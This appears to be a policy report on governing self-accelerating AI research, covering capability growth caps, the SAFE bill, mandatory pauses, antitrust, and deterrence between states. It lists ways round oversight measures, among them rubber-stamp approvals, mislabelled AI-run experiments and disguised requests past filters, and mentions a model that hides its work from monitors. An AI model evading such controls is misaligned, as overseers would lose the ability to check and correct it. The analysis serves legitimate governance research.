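| Measure | Growth in a year | Under a cap of eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, doubling every seven months | 3.3 times | Well within |
| Task length, doubling every four months | 8 times | Exactly at the cap |
| Task length, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 times | Breach |
| Raw compute, if it triples | 3 times | Well within |
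| Effective compute, if hardware and efficiency both triple | 9 times | Breach |
| Score on a test where the model already gets 60% | At most 1.7 times | Can never breach |

The first three rows use task length. The first two follow the trends that IFP and Anthropic report, and the third compares two Claude models released two years apart. Task length rose 180-fold between those models, or about 13-fold per year. A company and its critics would disagree about which row to use, since the company's lawyers would choose the first and the critics would choose the third.

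Doubling has no clear meaning for some measures. Epoch's capability index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one score, and a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as capable. A cap could instead limit how many points a company gains in a year compared with its earlier rate. But the margin of error on METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so nobody could be sure whether the company had exceeded a limit of twice its earlier rate.

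### When anyone would notice a breach

Suppose a company's progress suddenly speeds up to one doubling every two months. If the rule allows eightfold growth in a calendar year, the company reaches the limit after six months. If it allows no more than one doubling in any four-month period, the company breaks it shortly after the second month.

The shorter period gives an earlier warning but fits badly with how companies work, because capability jumps with each new model. A developer that introduced a model 2.8 times as capable as the last twice a year would stay at eightfold annual growth but break the four-month rule each time.

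Measurement error causes longer delays. Suppose any reading of a model's ability could be twice or half the true value. To be sure of a breach, evaluators comparing two readings would need to see growth at least four times what the cap allows. With a doubling every two months, that takes eight months:

$$\frac{2^{8/2}}{2^{8/4}} = \frac{16}{4} = 4$$

By then the model would be 16 times as capable by this measure, although the cap allowed only four times its starting capability. If the assessment itself took twelve weeks, as METR's did, the model would be roughly 40 times as capable before anyone had a firm finding.

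Smaller breaches take even longer to confirm. A company whose models doubled in ability every three months would also break the cap, but with the same measurement error, evaluators would need two years to be certain. Frequent testing would shorten these delays, because averaging many readings reduces the error, but a growth cap would still be much better for confirming an explosion than for catching one early. The need for frequent testing is another reason to have evaluators in place before setting a cap.

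### Limits on inputs, oversight and waiting periods

A company cannot know how capable a model will be before training it, so it could exceed a capability cap by accident. A limit on inputs avoids this problem because the company knows beforehand how much compute it plans to use, and evaluators can check the amount.

But a limit on inputs such as training compute becomes weaker as automated research improves. If a company may only triple its training compute each year, but automated researchers raise efficiency tenfold a year, its effective compute grows thirtyfold a year without breaking the rule. Limiting the compute available for AI-designed experiments would work better, because those experiments produce the improvements. It would depend on the same reporting figures, though, and raise the same disputes about whether people or AI designed an experiment.

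SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A milder oversight rule would still limit the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, research can go at most ten times as fast. It would be difficult to ensure that the oversight is "meaningful", since a reviewer who approves 500 changes a day is probably not reading them.

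Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another approach in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. He wants the wait to last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

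If every model has to wait before it can help build its successor, a 90-day rule allows about four successors a year, however fast the research goes. A 60-day rule allows about six, and Anthropic's 14-day rule allows 26. Anthropic's version would therefore barely slow a company that builds a few major models a year, while the legal version could matter a great deal if development cycles shrank to weeks.

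Evaluators would enforce a waiting period by checking dates and access logs, so nobody would have to measure capability. They could also use the wait to test the model. But the rule would not limit how much more capable each new model was, and companies could keep automating research with their previous model. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, or companies could present each one as a small update to the last. Still, a waiting period would be the easiest of these limits to enforce soon.

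### The 18-month delay

The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, those measures would begin in July 2028. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

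Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. In that time, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold, and one that doubles every two months grows 512-fold.

There is a reasonable case for delaying a growth cap. To set one now, CAISI would have to choose between measures that give contradictory results, and a bad choice could halt harmless work or permit almost anything. The case for delaying reporting and evaluator access as long is weaker, because neither requires a perfect measure of capability and CAISI would need the early readings as a baseline for any later cap. The sponsors could bring these two requirements forward and leave the cap at 18 months. Beyer was still asking for comments on the bill in November.

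### Objections from both sides

SAFE's text had been public for only three days by December 5, so many of the likely arguments against it come from debates over earlier bills. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The White House nevertheless restricted two companies' models that month.

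People who want lighter rules often prefer private verifiers licensed by the government. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares their work to a crash test, in which CAISI would decide how much risk was acceptable and the verifiers would test the product. This could bring in expertise that the government lacks. The verifiers would monitor AI companies continuously but might report to CAISI only twice a year. If capabilities doubled every two months, they would grow eightfold between reports. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues instead that direct regulation by CAISI is simpler because everyone already understands the roles.

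Companies also have less to gain from SAFE than from some earlier proposals. Trump officials wanted a federal law that overrode state AI rules. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called that goal a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. SAFE would let states adopt stronger protections, so developers would have new federal duties in addition to all their state ones.

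A more serious objection to a growth cap is that it could punish the wrong company. A developer a year behind that catches up quickly would breach the cap without producing any ability that did not already exist. The leader could grow more slowly, stay within the cap and build something far more dangerous. CAISI could avoid this by applying the cap only to models that surpass the best existing ones. Another change, suggested by IFP's criteria, would be to target the riskiest research and steer the spare compute towards useful applications and safety work.

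Representative Ro Khanna takes the opposite view from the industry. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that he planned a bill, with criminal penalties, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Anyone who thinks the danger is severe enough to justify a ban would find a cap that permits eightfold growth every year far too high.

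## What a mandatory pause on automated AI research would require

Employees of the leading AI companies backed the idea of a pause on July 28, 2026, when they published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026).

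The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools, so that slowing down would be an option later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

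The statement is short and does not define pacing. Two more detailed plans show how much the word can cover.

### Redirecting research or halting it

IFP would start by having CAISI write guidelines specifying which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, how much human oversight the rest needs, and how companies should divide resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. If a company crossed a risk threshold, officials would consider moving compute and staff away from the dangerous work. They could put some into safety research or strengthening society's defences, and the rest into helping more people use existing AI or building applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

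IFP wants the government to encourage this shift with incentives, but does not think today's automation justifies it. Its plan would become a mandatory pause only if Congress made it compulsory. IFP also leaves open which research the limits should cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures hardware in H100s,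 a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than $10^{22}$ FLOP but within those limits | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, and only with techniques on an approved list |
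| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility; countries must register these clusters within 120 days |

The ban on new training starts at a low level of computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, and CAIP's model bill only began to regulate training at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

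The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. They would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach $10^{24}$, so nobody could quickly train a banned model on unmonitored hardware.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let a developer build a more capable model within the same compute limit. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. The restrictions would cover training methods that greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. People could still use existing chatbots, develop AI for medical diagnosis or drug discovery, and sell AI chips within the coalition. Legality depends on the subject of the research, so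 inventing a much better training method would break the rules whether a person or an AI system did it.

The two plans differ most over when to act. IFP would wait for evidence that a threshold had been crossed. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that waiting makes control harder. Once a model can do AI research, inspectors have to watch what people use it for as well as what they train.

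That has already become a problem for MIRI's own draft. In 2025 its researchers thought existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for their use to matter much. By September 2026, agents were doing most of the work in OpenAI's research organisation, measured by hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar treaty and suggests either detecting forbidden work or ensuring that chips run only approved models. Both would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

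MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for their treaty, which calls for a complete halt, does not exist. They also offer a staged version that begins with a milder step, transparency between countries.

### Three possible scopes

A government could also order a pause narrower than MIRI's. It could require human approval for all AI-run research, cap the compute for AI-run experiments, or halt large training runs.

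| | Approval rule | Compute cap | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | AI systems starting research that no person has approved | AI-run experiments beyond a fixed amount of compute | Training runs above a fixed number of FLOP |
| What stays lawful | AI-run research of any size, once a person approves it | Experiments run by people, large training runs and sales | Smaller experiments, including AI-run ones, and use of existing models |
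| What an inspector could observe | Approval records, agents' logs and interviews with reviewers | Records of who or what started each computing job | Large clusters, their power use and the links between chips |
| Easiest way around it | Approving everything without reading it | Labelling AI-run experiments as human ones | Splitting a run into smaller ones, or finding more efficient methods |
| Main cost | Reviewers' time and slower research | Slower research and disputes over labels | Delay to the next generation of models |

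An approval rule could start soonest, because it needs no new hardware and companies can already log what their agents do. An inspector could look for approvals that came seconds after the request, or ask a reviewer to explain an experiment from the previous week. But a single approval for "improve training efficiency" could cover thousands of experiments, so the law would have to limit how much work one approval allows.

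A compute cap does not depend on how carefully people read, but deciding which compute to count is hard. AI systems doing research use compute to think, read results and write code as well as to run experiments. From outside, an agent planning its next experiment looks much like a chatbot answering a customer, since both are inference, the running of a trained model. A cap that counted only experiments would miss the planning, but counting all research compute would require inspectors to separate research from customer service.

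A training halt is the easiest kind of pause to check. The largest runs need thousands of chips working closely together, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. With 2025 methods, training also needed much faster links between chips than inference did, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow connections. But a training halt does not restrict automated research, which would need a separate rule.

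### A company's compute before and after a pause

The effect of a pause depends on which experiments it covers. For example, a hypothetical company might have 200 units of compute and use 36 of them for AI-run experiments, 30 to make models more capable and 6 to make them safer. Pausing all of these experiments would free 36 units, while pausing only the capability experiments would free 30. In either case, the company would decide how to use the freed compute unless the government specified its use.

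| Use of compute | Before | Approval rule | Compute cap | Training halt | Halt and cap together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 120 | 144 | 130 | 120 | 150 |
| Large training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-run capability experiments | 30 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| AI-run safety experiments | 6 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 36 |
| Experiments run by people | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

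Under the approval rule, the company's agents propose 1,800 experiments a week. Twenty reviewers, each with 30 hours a week, can review 600 of them at an hour each, so two-thirds of the AI-run work stops. The company sells the spare compute to customers. Safety experiments also fall by two-thirds, because the rule applies equally to all research. If reviewers spent two minutes on each proposal, two people could approve all 1,800, and the research would continue as before.

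The cap limits AI-run capability experiments to 10 units. Here the government also follows IFP's idea and has the company split the freed compute equally between customers and safety. The next large training run still goes ahead, but it uses fewer new ideas.

The training halt more than doubles automated capability research, because the company cannot use its 40 training units for a big run and instead uses them to run AI researchers. When the halt ends, the company can train a model with everything those researchers have found. A government worried about self-acceleration would therefore need to combine a training halt with a limit on research, as MIRI's draft does.

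The combined version leaves 25% more compute for customers and six times as much for safety experiments. Those figures overstate the benefits a little. Customers may not want 25% more of an aging model, and the company may not have enough safety researchers to use 36 units well, which is why IFP's plan would move staff as well as compute.

### Why research is harder to freeze than chips

Advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Governments can therefore count most new chips as they leave the factory. A better training method is harder to track because it may be only a few lines of code that a researcher can remember.

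Finding such a method often takes little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about $10^{21}$ FLOP. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and $10^{21}$ FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which a training run would need approval. Inspectors who looked only at chips would therefore have missed about half of the innovations.

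Those ideas steadily weaken any compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same hold on capabilities, a limit that starts at $L_0$ has to fall after $t$ years to

$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{3^t}$$

The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years, or about 15 months if automated research doubled the pace of this progress. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another discovery like it would immediately reduce the safe cluster size from 16 chips to about two. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body tighten limits right away for 30 days, but that helps only if someone reports the discovery.

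Inspectors do have one advantage, which is that a secret group would eventually need a big cluster to find out whether its idea worked. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods bring different gains at different scales. Scher suggests checking the code for training on monitored clusters for undeclared methods, which could expose hidden research when the group tried to use it.

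The review would not reach a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. While people do the research, a secret project also needs some of the few thousand to few tens of thousands of people with the right skills, and any of them could report it. Once AI can do the work, the project mainly needs chips, because AI systems are easy to copy and replace staff who might have left and talked to inspectors. Scher does see one benefit in automation, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

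### Where coding help becomes automated research

A pause on automated research also has to define it, and most researchers now use AI all day. Consider four requests that a researcher might make to the same model:

- Fix a bug in my experiment.
- Write the code for an experiment that I describe.
- Run the experiment and adjust the settings until it works.
- Find a way to make training cheaper, and show me the results on Monday.

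Most people would count the bug fix as coding help and the weekend project as automated research. The two requests between them are harder to classify. Adjusting settings is routine work, but a long enough search through settings can produce a new method.

A ban on any use of AI in research would stop nearly all research at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. If the ban covered only work that AI does without human involvement, it would stop very little, because a company could easily add a person to that work. At OpenAI, people already step in during many of the agents' longer tasks.

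Regulators could try to restrict AI use by subject and have models refuse to help with AI research. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses their filters already detect, but would struggle to prove to outsiders that the filters covered every model and chip. Users could also disguise their requests. A strict filter would block plenty of harmless work too, because a hospital that trains a model to read scans uses much of the same code as an AI company.

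Scher also suggests restricting the models themselves. Computer code could make up no more than 5% of a new model's training data, and the model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits would leave little doubt about what the model was for, but they would deprive every programmer of better coding tools and would not affect the capable models that companies already have.

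A pause might work better if it limited how much compute an AI agent may use before a person has to choose the next step. Fixing a bug would use far less than the limit, while a weekend of unsupervised experiments would exceed it. Inspectors could check compliance from computing records without deciding whose idea an experiment was. They would have to add up the compute used by related jobs, because a company could otherwise evade the limit by dividing one long project among a hundred agents.

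### Companies that slow down together

The government might need to order a pause because US antitrust law could prevent companies from agreeing to one themselves. The law restricts agreements between competitors, and slowing down together could count as an agreement to give customers a worse product.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei thought the companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

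Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days later, accusing them of an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also cite the July statement, which mentions the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. That line could help them because it suggests that each company would slow down only if the others did.

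The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they built the complaint from public statements. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, does not stop a company from independently following a rival's example. The companies can argue that this is all they did, and that the July signatories were employees rather than the companies.

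The plaintiffs object to companies making rules for one another, but not to a company slowing its own work for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks in the meantime. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors weigh whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether agencies need to give clearer guidance.

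Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller identifies several existing legal routes for coordinating, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Sharing a method for containing dangerous models, for example, is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay the next product by six months.

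A government order requiring every covered developer to stop a certain kind of research would remove most of the problem, because each developer would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals. Companies could send their figures to CAISI instead of to each other. The government could also decide how long the pause lasted and whom it covered, whereas an exemption would leave those choices to companies that might gain from keeping newcomers out.

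The government would have to issue a legally binding order. A White House request for a voluntary slowdown, in the style of the September accord, might leave companies open to antitrust lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies that had acted together to raise prices. A US waiver would not settle the companies' legal position in Europe, and Constantin notes that they have nobody there to ask for one.

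No US law yet provides for such an order. SAFE's limits on capability growth are the nearest thing in Congress to a general pause.

### The case against a pause

The simplest argument against a pause is that people would lose the potential benefits of faster research. IFP lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, and many people could die if an important treatment were delayed by even a year. IFP proposes moving resources towards applications, so that a pause in one kind of research need not slow innovation overall. That is persuasive for a compute cap, under which the invented company served more customers than before. It is much less persuasive for a halt that might last decades, because many future benefits would depend on models that nobody could build.

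MIRI's researchers acknowledge this drawback, as well as losses to industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs these harms. But in the 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, even assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower could reasonably reject a decades-long halt but still support a pause of a few months if AI development suddenly accelerated.

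Foreign rivals are a harder problem for a pause in one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. IFP puts the usual Chinese lag at about eight months. A national pause would therefore gain little time, and the United States would give up the lead that might persuade a rival to negotiate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) partly answers the concern that a leading country would lose its lead by pausing. In its economic model, a country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the original gap suggests. A joint pause can last only so long in the model, because as computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier and the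 other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or more than 25 if both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that governments would need to keep attending to a pause after it begins.

A pause could also drive research into secrecy. Companies now publish some figures on automation and let METR examine their data. If the work became a crime, anyone who continued would hide it. Scher expects most researchers to stop, because investors would withdraw and researchers would fear prison. Total effort might fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls this estimate speculative.

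Automation makes that estimate less reassuring. If a tenth of the researchers carried on in secret, and AI multiplied what each could do by ten, they would supply as much research labour as the whole field did without AI. Having far fewer chips for experiments would slow them down, but they might need only one good idea and access to one large cluster.

Governments could look for hidden projects by searching homes and computers, monitoring employees with software, and running undercover operations. Scher warns that they could also use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI's researchers reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom far more. That may be true, but it justifies surveillance only if superintelligence is close. A narrower pause at known companies would need much less surveillance, because inspectors could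 work from computing records and the companies' own logs.

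## Informing allies and rival states

While a government decides how to respond to a company that is using AI to speed up its own AI research, foreign governments may be watching the same company. A rival that fears falling behind could race to catch up, steal the company's models or attack its data centres. The rival's choice will depend partly on what the first government tells it and when.

### Deterrence by sabotage

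*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

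"Superintelligence Strategy" warns mainly of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rivals would feel threatened whether or not the leading country kept control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let that country overpower the rest.

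Hendrycks and colleagues set out an example of how a rival's actions might escalate:

1. Espionage: spies read the developer's messages and get into its buildings and its employees' devices.
2. Covert sabotage: they steal model weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks: hackers delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
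4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities: the rival attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This is also an escalation ladder, but a foreign government takes the steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their ladders to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want countries to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, because a country that protected its AI projects from attack would seem to be preparing to dominate others.

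Transparency into data centres would help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The threat of sabotage would give each country leverage to demand inspections. In an idea that Hendrycks and colleagues call speculative, AI systems might one day inspect a site's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, which would protect trade secrets.

### Whether the threat would work

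Deterrence of this kind depends on noticing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The US government might mistake a Chinese cloud-computing programme for a push towards superintelligence, or miss a better training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Spying also causes problems, because the access that lets a country monitor a rival also lets it steal the rival's secrets.

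Self-acceleration is especially hard to see from outside. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, got widely varying estimates from different methods. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge it from intercepted messages and satellite images.

The rival also has to decide when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation on their own is a clear red line. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive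 it would have to be.

That is a good answer about making threats but a weaker one about carrying them out. OpenAI's agents, for example, still do very little high-level planning. A rival would have to find out when that changed, which could be difficult even for an evaluator inside the company.

There may also be too little time. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. But if it took six months, and a rival needed eleven weeks to be sure, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, about two-fifths of the time would be gone.

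Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that using force against AI projects assumes that outsiders can spot a certain level of progress and interrupt it, and that interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human AI.

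Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to disrupt than that. Most labs have lax security, the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. Sabotage could be useful even if it did not stop a project, because a developer that expected attacks would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

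The threat might still not be believable. In 2018, the United States warned that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

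Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States improve its intelligence, keep up in AI and make its systems hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attacks. Mazarr's approach makes most sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects. METR's finding does not settle whether it will, because a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks is uneven but also sudden.

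Resilience can conflict with transparency. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would protect them from attack but make it harder for foreign inspectors to confirm a later pause.

The critics make a strong case that large attacks are a poor basis for stability. But a rival can try espionage and quiet interference without being certain of anything or making a threat. A government with a company whose AI development is accelerating rapidly should therefore assume that its rivals know something about it and may have misunderstood it.

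### Whom to tell first

Suppose government evaluators confirm that AI does nearly all the research at a US company and that its rate of progress has tripled. The government could keep the finding to itself, tell its allies first, or tell allies and rivals together.

| Choice | What the government gains | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Tell no one | Protection for the company's lead and methods | Sabotage, if a rival finds out and assumes the worst |
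| Tell allies first | Help with chip controls, testing and matching limits | A leak, and a rival's suspicion that a coalition is forming against it |
| Tell allies and rivals together | The best chance of a joint limit | A race, because rivals learn that automating research works |

Secrecy may not be possible. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about security at AI labs, a capable foreign intelligence service could find out anyway, and the government would mostly be keeping the news from its allies. Employees might also disclose it. In the closest real case, METR published its finding about Anthropic, so the Chinese government could read it at the same time as everyone else.

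Secrecy also becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a rival starts six months behind and keeps to the old pace while the company moves $s$ times as fast, the gap after $t$ months, measured in months of ordinary progress, is

$$6 + (s-1)t$$

If AI progress became three times as fast, the gap after six months of secrecy would be 18 months. A rival that heard immediately would face a gap a third as large and have more time to negotiate. The real gap might grow more slowly, since the rival could copy or steal some of the advances, but it would still have more reason to panic if it found out late.

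Telling allies first has practical benefits. Taiwan and the Netherlands are home to TSMC and ASML, so their cooperation would matter if the government wanted to slow a rival's access to chips. Allies could also check whether AI development was accelerating at their own companies. They have a claim to know, because losing control of a powerful AI system would endanger them too. The June export control order against Anthropic led to talk of an American "kill switch", which shows the risk of leaving allies out.

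But every additional government briefed makes a leak more likely. If a rival learned from a leak that Washington had spent three months briefing its allies, it might reasonably suspect a joint bid for dominance. A head start of a few days would give allies time to prepare without creating much suspicion.

A joint limit with rivals requires talks that include them. But a rival that learns a country's AI research is now three times as fast might decide to automate its own. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. That is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a government can notify a rival without trusting it.

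A government's message to a rival would be less alarming if it also announced a restriction. The government could report that progress had tripled, that it had stopped unsupervised research at the company, and that it was willing to discuss how others could check this. The rival would then have some reason to wait. The government should therefore prepare the restriction first, tell allies shortly before it takes effect, and tell rivals when it does. If a rival already seems to know about the progress, waiting for a finished plan could be a mistake.

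The opposite approach is to move the research into a secret national project. Wasil and colleagues suggested a national project as a fallback if talks with China failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be easy to see by satellite, likely to provoke an attack and vulnerable to one.

### What to disclose at each rung

A government can describe the size of an acceleration and its own response without revealing how the company achieved the speedup. It would withhold model weights, code, training methods and logs of experiments. Even a small hint could help a rival, because researchers can develop many new methods with very little hardware. A rival told only that the gains came from a new kind of reinforcement learning might work out the method on its own.

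| Rung | What to tell allies | What to tell rivals | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and compute reporting | How the government defines and measures automation | The same | Public guidelines and regular talks |
| Resident evaluators | A rough range for the acceleration, and how much research people no longer review | That government testers are inside the company, and what would lead to a restriction | National AI institutes for allies; a standing dialogue for rivals |
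| Stop order | Which model is affected, why, and who will lose access | That the government has halted a model, and any warning signs to look for | Direct calls to allies; an incident line to rivals |
| Mandatory pause | Which research must stop, when, and under what conditions it could resume | The same, with an offer to negotiate matching limits and inspections | Leaders first, then technical talks |

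A range such as "two to four times as fast" would be enough for another government to plan with, and the evidence may not support anything more precise. Sharing detailed figures for each type of research task would be riskier, since a rival could use them to decide where to look for improvements.

Warnings about dangerous behaviour are easier to share. If a model has learned to hide its work from monitors, a rival training a similar model faces the same problem and gains little competitive advantage from hearing about it. The warning should describe what the model did and how staff noticed, but not how they trained it.

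The rival may not believe what a government tells it. Arnold expects countries to consider spreading false information that understates their progress, to avoid sabotage. Outside checks would help most, but until they exist, a government could build some credibility by sending routine messages that the other side can compare with its own intelligence.

### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably hope for similar insight into the United States.

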